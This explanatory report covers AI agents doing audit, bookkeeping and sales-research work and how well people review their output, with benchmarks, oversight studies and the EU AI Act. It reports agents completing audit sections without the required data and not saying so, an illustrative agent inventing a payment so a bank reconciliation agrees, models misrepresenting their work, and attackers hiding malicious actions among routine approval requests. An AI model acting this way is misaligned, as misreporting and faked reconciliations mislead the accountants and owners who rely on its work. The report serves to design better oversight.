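In an audit, outside accountants check whether the evidence supports a company's accounts. They record their checks, evidence and conclusions in spreadsheets called workpapers. In *FinancialAuditBench*, Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) had eleven models complete 45 workpapers for six invented companies, with an average of 179 files per company. Most of the researchers worked at Modus Audit, which has a commercial interest in the field.

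Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It met every marking criterion in 69.17% of attempts and passed 44.44% of the workpapers in all eight attempts. On average it met 95.84% of the criteria, but each workpaper has about ten. If each criterion had an independent 95.84% chance of being met, only about 65% of workpapers would meet all ten. The criteria also cover only a sample of each workpaper, so one that passes can still contain errors.

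Success depended heavily on the type of workpaper.

| Workpaper | Average pass rate across the models | Auditors' estimated time by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness of ledger entries | 94.51% | 2–4 hours |
| Money owed to suppliers | 68.18% | 4–6 hours |
| Cash | 56.06% | 3–5 hours |
| Revenue | 7.58% | 8–12 hours |
| Money owed by customers | 4.17% | 6–10 hours |

An accounting firm could make a table like this from its own tests and use it to decide which work to give an agent. The agents usually took between 7 and 12 minutes, so they could save a lot of time even after a careful review. However, auditors found that the agents wrote too much about how they had reached an answer and too little about what the evidence showed, which makes the agents' workpapers slower to review.

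Auditors who read the agents' work also found that the agents tended to complete sections even when they lacked the necessary data. One test required transactions from after the year-end, which the company had not supplied. Agents tested transactions from the current year and completed the section without noting that they could not do the required test.

The scores also depend on reasoning effort. Astra passed 43.61% of attempts at medium effort, the setting most models used, and 71.11% at the maximum. The cost per workpaper rose from $2.96 to $8.27, a small increase compared with the cost of an hour of an auditor's time.

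Results also depend on the test. Astra passed 88.1% of the finance tasks in *OfficeTown*, a collection of tasks from simulated organisations (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026). A firm that reads only one of these studies could easily expect far too much or too little from the same model.

### Accountants who work with AI

These tests measure agents working alone. Evidence from real firms is more favourable to AI, because accountants can correct its work. *Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025) combined a survey of 277 accountants with data from 79 small and mid-sized firms that used AI-based accounting software. Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week and, according to the trade publication CFO Dive, logged more billable hours.

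The firms had chosen to use AI, so they may have differed from others in ways that also made them more productive. Choi and Xie acknowledged this problem when they registered a follow-up experiment with about 300 accountants, in which only some would have AI assistance.

The benefit also depends on who checks the work. Stanford's business school reports that senior accountants stepped in when the software's confidence dropped. Junior staff were more likely to accept its output, even when it was marked as uncertain, and they gained less from using the software. A firm that has its least experienced person check the agent's work may therefore lose much of the benefit. MIT Sloan concludes that the profession needs training in AI and clear standards for oversight.

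### A reconciliation that agrees by mistake

Reconciliation is an important defence against errors in the books, but totals can match even when the books are wrong. In a sample task from *APEX-Accounting*, an agent had to reconcile a law firm's record of costs paid on behalf of clients with the ledger. Muse Spark 1.1 found that both balances were $0.00 and concluded that the ledger needed no correction. But the firm had recorded $23,500 in fees for contract lawyers as an ordinary expense when they belonged in the account for client costs. The agent never opened the document that explained how to record those fees.

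An invented entry can also make two balances agree. In a made-up example, an agent closes the October books for a small company. Someone has recorded a customer's $1,200 payment twice, and nobody has recorded a $40 bank fee. The ledger therefore shows $30,200 in cash, while the bank statement shows $28,960. The agent finds the fee on the statement and records it. To remove the remaining $1,200 difference, it adds a payment for office supplies that the company never bought.

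| Date | Entry | Ledger | Bank statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October | Opening balance | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| 6 October | Payment from Dunmore, invoice 218 | +$1,200 | +$1,200 |
| 7 October | Payment from Dunmore, invoice 218 | +$1,200 | **No such line** |
| 15 October | Wages | −$8,500 | −$8,500 |
| 22 October | Payment from Castell, invoice 221 | +$6,300 | +$6,300 |
| 31 October | Bank fee | −$40 | −$40 |
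| 31 October | Office supplies | −$1,200 | **No such line** |
| 31 October | Closing balance | $28,960 | $28,960 |

The closing balances now agree, and the ledger still balances because the false entry has two equal sides. But the company's recorded profit is $1,200 too low. So is the recorded amount customers owe, because the ledger shows Dunmore has paid twice. If Dunmore has another unpaid invoice, the company may never ask for the money.

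A reviewer can find the invented entry by comparing the ledger with the bank statement line by line. Two ledger entries have no matching line on the statement, and they cancel each other out. The second is also suspicious because the agent added it on the last day of the month for exactly the sum it could not explain.

An entry without a matching line can be legitimate, because a payment sent on 31 October may not reach the bank until November. Accountants allow for such delays with this formula:

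ledger balance = bank balance + receipts not yet on the statement − payments not yet on the statement

An agent could wrongly list both unmatched entries as delays, and the balances would still agree, because 28,960 + 1,200 − 1,200 = 28,960. The reviewer therefore needs evidence for each entry. A payment received on 7 October should have reached the bank well before the end of the month. For the office supplies, the reviewer can ask for the supplier's invoice. If the agent has invented the invoice too, the payment will still be missing from November's statement.

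The right correction is to reverse the second Dunmore entry. This also brings the ledger to $28,960, so a reviewer can't tell from the closing balance which correction the agent made.

The statement should come directly from the bank. The company's own list of receipts would probably include both Dunmore payments, because it draws on the same ledger. Agents in *FinancialAuditBench* checked customers' debts against a client's own report of its receipts instead of the bank statement.

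### When an agent learns that the totals disagree

Software that tells an agent when its totals don't match can make the agent less likely to report a real problem. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave six models bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts for simulated businesses. The models had to write the ledger entries, cite a document for each and produce a balance sheet, which lists what a company owns and owes. In 230 of the 710 cases, the documents contradicted each other, and the right response was to identify the contradiction and leave the accounts blank.

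Models often wrote correct entries but added them up wrongly. In one experiment, software calculated the balance sheet from a model's own entries, showed the model any differences from the balance sheet it had produced, and let it revise its answer once. The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points in the three models tested.

But the same feedback made the models worse at identifying contradictions. The share they identified correctly fell by 52 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 17 points for Qwen 3 235B. A 13-point fall for Gemini 3 Flash may be due to chance. Tumpati and colleagues think that a list of differences leads a model to reconcile documents that it should question. The effect was mild in models that were already good at spotting contradictions, so stronger models may be less affected.

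A company can reduce the risk by having the agent look for contradictions before it sees whether the totals match. The company also needs to let the agent leave a difference unexplained, for example by adding a line to the reconciliation marked "unresolved: $1,200".

The models were also poor at citing evidence. When Gemini 3 Flash chose the right accounts and amount for an entry, it still cited the wrong documents 52% of the time. Stronger instructions about citations lowered this by only 1.4 points, while removing irrelevant documents lowered it by 26.4. Sorting the documents by supplier or transaction before the agent starts may therefore help. The reviewer still has to open each document.

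### Preparer, reviewer and poster

Accountants have long guarded against false entries by dividing the work. One person prepares an entry, another reviews it against the documents, and a third posts it to the ledger. Someone who did all three could invent a payment and approve it.

| Role | Who does it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Preparer | The agent | Save draft entries with their documents |
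| Reviewer | An accountant who did not prepare the entries | Approve or reject a draft |
| Poster | A second employee, or simple software | Add approved entries to the ledger, unchanged |

This works only if each role has its own login. An agent that uses the accountant's login can approve its own entries, and the ledger will show the accountant's name. The posting software should also compare each entry with the version the reviewer approved and reject it if anything has changed.

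If a reviewer corrects a draft, someone else should check the correction, because the reviewer has then prepared part of the entry. Reviewers may be tempted to make corrections themselves because this is often quicker than sending the draft back.

Wei and colleagues use a similar division in their simulated organisations, where saving a document, accepting it and sharing it are separate actions. Before a document goes to a wider group, the software checks that the current version has been accepted and that the recipients are allowed to see it. The reviewers are language models, so the simulation doesn't show how well the arrangement works with people.

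A small company may not have three people for this. If it has one bookkeeper, the agent can prepare the entries, the bookkeeper can review and post them, and the owner can read the bank statement each month. The owner doesn't need to know much accounting to notice a payment to an unfamiliar supplier. In the October example, though, the invented payment appears only in the ledger, so the owner would also need the list of unmatched entries to catch it.

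### A second model as checker

A company could also have another model check the agent's work before a person sees it. The best recent evidence on this comes from *FinancialAuditBench*, in which Huang and colleagues gave ten models the same 45 completed workpapers and told them to correct any errors and leave correct work alone. Thirteen of the workpapers met all the criteria.

After Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the workpapers, 28 of the 45 passed. This is a large improvement, but 17 still had errors. When several other models, including GPT-6 Astra, did the review, only 15 passed. Some workpapers scored lower after review than before. It is safer for the checking model to list suspected errors with the evidence, and for a person to decide what to change.

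*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied this narrower task of finding errors. Its test, FinED-Bench, contains more than 900 financial documents from nine kinds of situation, with errors that the researchers inserted. Models such as GPT-4o and Qwen3-14B struggled to find the errors, especially in the most complex cases, though they did better when they reasoned before answering. Both models are old, so current ones may do considerably better. The study also leaves out balance sheets and income statements, two of the documents an accountant would most want to check.

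A second model can make the same mistake as the first. In one *APEX-Accounting* task, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reported the floor area of a new lease as the company's total. In another, Sol and Muse Spark 1.1 took the same wrong cost from the same source. These models come from different developers, so using a checker from another developer doesn't guarantee an independent check.

Even so, a second model can be worthwhile if people continue to review carefully. Suppose an agent prepares 400 entries and gets 20 wrong. A person who catches 70% of the errors misses 6. If a second model first catches 60% of them, 8 remain for the person, who would then miss 2.4 on average at the same catch rate.

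The reviewer's catch rate will probably fall, because the remaining errors are harder to find and a model has already approved the entries. If h is the new catch rate, the reviewer misses 8 · (1 − h) errors, which is fewer than 6 as long as h is above 25%. Below that, the company would do better without the second model. The company can measure h by adding a few known errors to the entries after the model has checked them and counting how many the reviewer finds.

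### A brief before a customer meeting

Salespeople use agents to gather facts about a customer before a meeting. A mistake in these facts rarely does as much harm as a false entry in the books, but it can embarrass the salesperson or lead to a poor offer.

In an invented example, a salesperson is due to meet Fennick Logistics Ltd in October 2026 and asks an agent for a short brief. The agent returns four claims.

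| Claim | Source | What the salesperson finds |
|---|---|---|
| Fennick employs 140 people | Its annual accounts for 2025 | The company registration number matches |
| It has just opened a depot in Leeds | A news article from September 2026 | The article is about Fennick Logistics Group, an unrelated company |
| Its finance director is Dana Whitlock | A press release from May 2023 | Right company, but its website now names someone else |
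| It is unhappy with its current supplier | None | The agent guessed this from a short email |

The second claim has a real, recent source that supports it, so it would pass an ordinary citation check. To catch this kind of error, the salesperson has to check which company the source describes. The agent should start with the registration number, website and address from the customer record instead of searching by name alone. It can then note which of these details appear in each source. News articles rarely give a registration number, so the salesperson may have to compare the address or the directors' names.

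Each claim also needs the date on which it was true, which can be much earlier than the date the agent opened the page or even the date the page was published. For example, the number of employees may come from accounts that Fennick published in April 2026 to describe the company as it was in December 2025. Job titles go out of date quickly, so the software could mark any that are more than six months old for another check.

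The fourth claim may be a reasonable guess, but the brief should label it as one and quote the email. The salesperson probably knows better than the agent whether the customer always writes short emails.

Someone should review anything from the brief before it enters the customer record. A brief is used for one meeting, but colleagues may rely on the record for years, and other agents may use it as a source. If the claim about the Leeds depot gets into the record, the next brief can cite the record as evidence for it, much as ChatGPT and Gemini cited KPMG's faulty report.

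The agent should therefore be able to read the customer record but only propose changes to it. Each proposal can show the old value, the new value, and the source with its date. The salesperson accepts or rejects each proposal separately. In this case, the salesperson would accept the number of employees and reject the depot and the guess about the supplier. The finance director's name can wait until the meeting, when the salesperson can ask.

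## How well people review agent work

A salesperson who accepts or rejects an agent's proposals one by one can still accept a wrong one. Missed errors are hard to count in ordinary work because nobody knows how many errors the proposals contained. To measure how often reviewers miss them, researchers can plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch.

### Drafts from "ALEX-3"

In May 2026, researchers at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) warned in Harvard Business Review against treating AI agents like employees. They based the warning on an experiment that Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) describe in a preliminary draft, *Putting AI on the Org Chart*.

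The team surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources (HR) and finance who all regularly reviewed documents in their field. Of these, 813 later took part in the experiment and passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. The HR managers reviewed job descriptions, and the finance managers reviewed budget documents.

Everyone in the same field got the same documents but read different accounts of who had written them. Some read that they had drafted the documents themselves with an AI tool. Others read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee on their department's organisation chart, and the rest read that it was Alex, a recently hired person.

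The table compares the "AI tool" and "AI employee" groups. The last two columns cover only the 23% of surveyed managers who said their company lists AI agents on its organisation chart.

| Result | "AI tool", all managers | Change with "AI employee" | "AI tool", agents on chart | Change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 41% | −0.4 points | 37% | −7.1 points |
| Asked for another reviewer | 46% | +2.6 points | 50% | +22.1 points |
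| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 59% | −1.7 points | 51% | −9.3 points |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | 14% | +3.2 points | 19% | +8.4 points |

The 41% figure is probably the most useful one for a company planning its reviews. At that rate, about 6 wrong replies would get through in the earlier example of 200, instead of 3.

Calling the author an AI employee had no detectable effect on managers as a whole, only on those whose companies already had agents on the organization chart. If those managers took part at the same rate as the others, there were only about 60 of them in each group. Their companies also tended to be larger and were more often in technology. Wiles and colleagues found that company size, industry and daily AI use did not explain the pattern, but it would be good to see the result replicated.

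Most readers will have seen this finding stated too broadly. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers found 18% fewer errors but does not mention that this applies only to a subgroup. Rogelberg's *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (2026) also leaves this out. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* reports the result correctly.

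Matthew Kropp of BCG told Rogelberg that the requests for another reviewer amounted to "passing the buck", but that is debatable. Managers gained three reward tickets for requesting a second review if they had found fewer than half of the errors, and lost three if they had found more. Since they found well below half on average, asking was often the right decision. In companies with agents on the chart, managers who saw the "AI employee" label checked less well, but more of them got help when they needed it, because the label made their requests fit their actual performance about 17 percentage points more often.

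The evidence that managers felt less responsible is weaker than the evidence that they found fewer errors, but acting on it takes little effort. Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who answers for its mistakes, according to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. A company can also describe a draft as the output of a tool the clerk used, which makes it clear that the draft is the clerk's work.

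### A faster display that made people too confident

The BCG documents came with no record of how they were produced. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied reviewers who could see every step. Its three studies each involved 12 employees of a large technology company and used Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that shows its plan, actions and screenshots.

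In the first study, participants supervised several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Another participant said, "I'm just gonna trust it," after seeing that the agent was not using the official website.

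The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so the ranking is uncertain. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still make a mistake in one step, such as misreading a price.

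For the third study, the researchers combined the list of requirements with the full log. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and a link to the relevant step. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the standard one. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

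| Result | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display saved time but did not help people catch more wrong answers. The small gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that participants had rejected with the standard display. People who accepted a wrong answer felt more confident in it with the new display, but with so few people, the increase could be anything from negligible to very large.

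The ticks may have been part of the cause, because the researchers based them on the agent's log. If the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the reviewer saw a green tick. A company that builds such a list should base each tick on an independent check, such as a comparison with the customer's record, and leave the tick off where no check exists.

Participants in this study accepted 46% of the wrong answers. Volunteers shown Hossain and colleagues' four approval screens allowed 24% to 55% of unsafe requests. These tests are too different to average, but none of them supports assuming that a reviewer will catch nearly everything.

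### Bias, fatigue and loss of skill

Automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily, can affect even a rested expert reviewing the first item of the day. It may explain why people trusted Magentic-UI's steps when they looked reasonable. Mitchell and colleagues also point to anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

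But people also miss errors for reasons other than automation bias. Managers in the BCG experiment who believed a person had written the documents also found about 41% of the errors. Much of the difficulty was probably that errors are hard to find in 20 minutes. To measure automation bias properly, researchers have to compare people who see the AI's answer with people who do the same task without it.

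Approval fatigue builds up with the number of requests, so a break should reduce it. The evidence for it in agent work is mostly complaints. Mitchell and colleagues cite software developers who describe supervising agents as stultifying. They also cite a 2017 study of repeated alerts in medical software, where tired staff start to ignore warnings. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because a medical alert appears when the software suspects a problem, whereas an agent may request approval for every routine email. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers made only 12 decisions each, too few to show what happens after several hundred.

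A company can look for reviewer fatigue in its own records. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether people spend less time on each request while approving just as many. Faster approvals can also mean a reviewer has become more skilled, so the company needs to check accuracy as well.

Reviewers lose skill much more slowly, and a break doesn't restore it. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when it fails. A bookkeeper who has only approved an agent's reconciliations for two years may no longer notice an odd entry.

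There is little direct evidence that using agents makes people worse at reviewing agents' work. Mitchell and colleagues mention early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but these findings don't show whether those people later became worse at finding errors. The junior accountants who accepted uncertain entries in Choi and Xie's study may never have had the skill to judge them. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that someone who always uses an agent may never learn the work well enough to check it.

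### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues combine these mechanisms to argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. Some steps of the argument have more support than others.

| Step | Main support |
|---|---|
| Agents produce more steps and text than a person can follow | Studies of people who use coding agents |
| People start to rely on shortcuts, such as trusting the plan or assuming that code is right because it passes its tests | Studies of coding agents and chatbots |
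| Having become passive, they lose track of what the system is doing | Older research on automation, plus developers' own accounts |
| With less practice, their skills decline | Bainbridge's work and studies of other AI systems |
| Developers train models on careless approvals, and the models produce work that is easier to approve but no better | An inference from research on chatbots that flatter users |

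The first two steps are well supported, and the Magentic-UI studies are consistent with them. The next two rely more on research about people who monitor machines, which Mitchell and colleagues trace partly to aviation. A pilot watches one system continuously and may have only seconds to take over, whereas an accounts clerk reviews separate items, can usually stop to think, and may still do some of the work by hand. Skills could therefore fade more slowly in an office, but pilots have to keep practising, and few companies require that of clerks.

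None of the studies the paper describes in detail tests the same people before and after months of supervising agents. For office work, the claim that oversight wears down the people doing it is therefore a reasonable hypothesis that still needs testing. Mitchell and colleagues present the last step, in which careless approvals make later models worse, as a potential risk.

One of three objections the paper answers is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person must approve. They add that better reasoning makes some failures worse, such as invented tool results. This second point looks weaker now, because GPT-6 Astra misrepresented its work much less often than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests.

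Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they argue that tired people don't read explanations closely and that an explanation can itself be wrong. The Magentic-UI results support their argument, since people accepted the same number of errors with the improved display as without it.

The third argument is that better-trained models will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated. They also point out that developers train models partly on ratings from users, who tend to prefer fluent, confident answers even when those answers make them less careful.

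More reliable models could make reviewers harder to motivate. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that companies may have to pay more for effective oversight as AI improves, according to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. A simple calculation, separate from their model, shows how this could happen. Suppose reading an item carefully takes $1 worth of effort, and the company pays reviewers a bonus for each error they find. If careful readers find every error, the bonus must exceed $20 to make careful reading worthwhile when 5% of items contain an error, and $200 when 0.5% do.

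### When more requests make review worse

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a model to show how asking a person about every action an agent takes can reduce safety. The reviewer is simulated, so the results are not findings about real people.

The model assumes that a reviewer judges the first C requests perfectly and then gets worse with each one. After ℓ requests, the chance of a correct judgement is

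r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

With C = 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points with each further request until reaching the minimum of 20% at request 65.

As an illustration, suppose an office agent makes 100 requests in a day, 10 of them harmful. If a reviewer sees all 100 in random order, they have, on average, about a 56% chance of judging each one correctly, so between four and five harmful requests get through. If software instead picks out the 30 riskiest requests for review, including nine of the harmful ones, the reviewer judges those 30 almost perfectly. Only about one harmful request then gets through, usually the one the software missed.

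Turan tested the idea on 125 actions by coding agents, for which a language model had estimated the risk. The last two columns show the share of dangerous actions that went ahead.

| Requests the reviewer can judge before tiring (C) | Best share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions allowed at that share | Dangerous actions allowed when the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
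| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A company shouldn't copy the 64%, because two thirds of the test actions were dangerous or required approval, and the software was poor at identifying them. Turan acknowledges that the result follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. The formula also leaves out recovery after a break. The model does show that a request for approval, even for a harmless action, uses up attention that the reviewer may need for a later request.

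The order of the requests matters too. In this model, adding harmless requests at the end would do no damage if the reviewer saw the riskiest ones first. Approval prompts usually can't be sorted this way because an agent sends them as it works, but a company can easily sort a queue of finished drafts by risk.

An attacker could exploit a reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many routine ones. In Turan's simulation, when the software sent 88% of routine actions for review, the malicious action got through 40% of the time after 50 routine ones. When the software sent 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 routine actions. An office could face a similar attack if outsiders can trigger requests, for example by sending many invoices.

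### Planting errors and other remedies

The model supports having fewer, better-chosen reviews. The easiest way to cut the number is to give the agent fewer tools or keep it in draft mode. The company has to decide in advance which of the remaining actions are risky, since people disagree about this. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers, the pragmatic one considered 87 of the 125 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Someone should also check a sample of the actions that no longer require approval, or the company won't find out what its rules miss.

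A company can test whether its reviews work by planting errors, as the researchers did. If it adds 20 errors to a month's entries and the reviewer finds 14, the estimated catch rate is 70%, though with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. If the reviewer finds 70 of 100, the range narrows to about 60–79%.

The catch rate also gives an estimate of how many real errors remain. If the same reviewer found 21 real errors, there were probably about 21 ÷ 0.7 = 30 in total, so about 9 are still there.

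Planting errors to test a reviewer works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Planted spelling mistakes would make the reviewer seem better at finding errors than they are. An accounts department could instead plant errors its own agent has made before, such as an invented payment or an invoice matched to the wrong supplier. The software has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove every one before any document is sent or any payment is made.

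Planted errors also give reviewers something to find when the agent rarely makes mistakes, which may help them stay alert. When a reviewer misses one, Mitchell and colleagues suggest a break, a change of task or more training. They warn that companies could misuse this monitoring to judge staff performance, and that reviewers may start to aim for a good score. Telling reviewers about the test in advance and reporting results by team instead of by individual would reduce both problems.

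Forming a view before seeing the agent's answer is meant to counter anchoring. In the earlier example of the faulty kettle, the reviewer could read the customer's message first and write down "faulty, so repair or replace". The draft's refusal under the 30-day rule would then stand out. Doing this for every part of a long report is impractical because the reviewer would end up doing the whole job. It suits tasks that depend on one judgement, such as a refund or the treatment of an unusual cost. Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that users may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI, so a company may have to require reviewers to form their own view first.

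Rotation can mean moving people to a different task when they tire, or having them regularly do the same task without the agent. For example, a bookkeeper could reconcile one account a month unaided. Only the unaided work maintains their skill. It also lets the company measure how long staff take to do the task manually and how often they make errors, which are both inputs to the earlier delegation formula.

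Reviewers also need enough time for each item. Managers who got through all five documents in the BCG experiment had four minutes for each. A company can test how fast its reviewers can work by planting the same kind of errors in items reviewed at two speeds. If the catch rate hardly changes, the faster speed is fine. A daily target for the number of items reviewed pushes reviewers to spend less time on each, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing targets that discourage careful checking.

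Researchers have not tested most of these remedies on people who spend months reviewing the work of office agents. A company can also use a planted-error test to check whether a remedy helps, by running the test before and after introducing the remedy.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems are mainly those used for certain decisions about people or built into regulated products.

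Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system safely. The article names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

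The EU postponed these duties in a law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the act, such as recruitment and consumer credit checks, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Most of the office work described here does not normally count as high-risk under the act. This includes revising a contract, researching a report, answering a question about a delivery, updating contact details and reconciling a bank account. The act lists AI that helps judges research and interpret the law as high-risk, but not an agent that a company's lawyer uses to prepare a filing.

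Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Mitchell and colleagues criticise such rules for specifying what overseers must be able to do without addressing whether people can realistically do it at every decision. A reviewer who understands automation bias can still approve a wrong answer.

A company also has to check whether a new task makes an agent high-risk. An agent that drafts job descriptions, like those the HR managers reviewed, probably falls outside the high-risk rules. If the same agent then ranks the applicants, it becomes high-risk and Article 14 applies.
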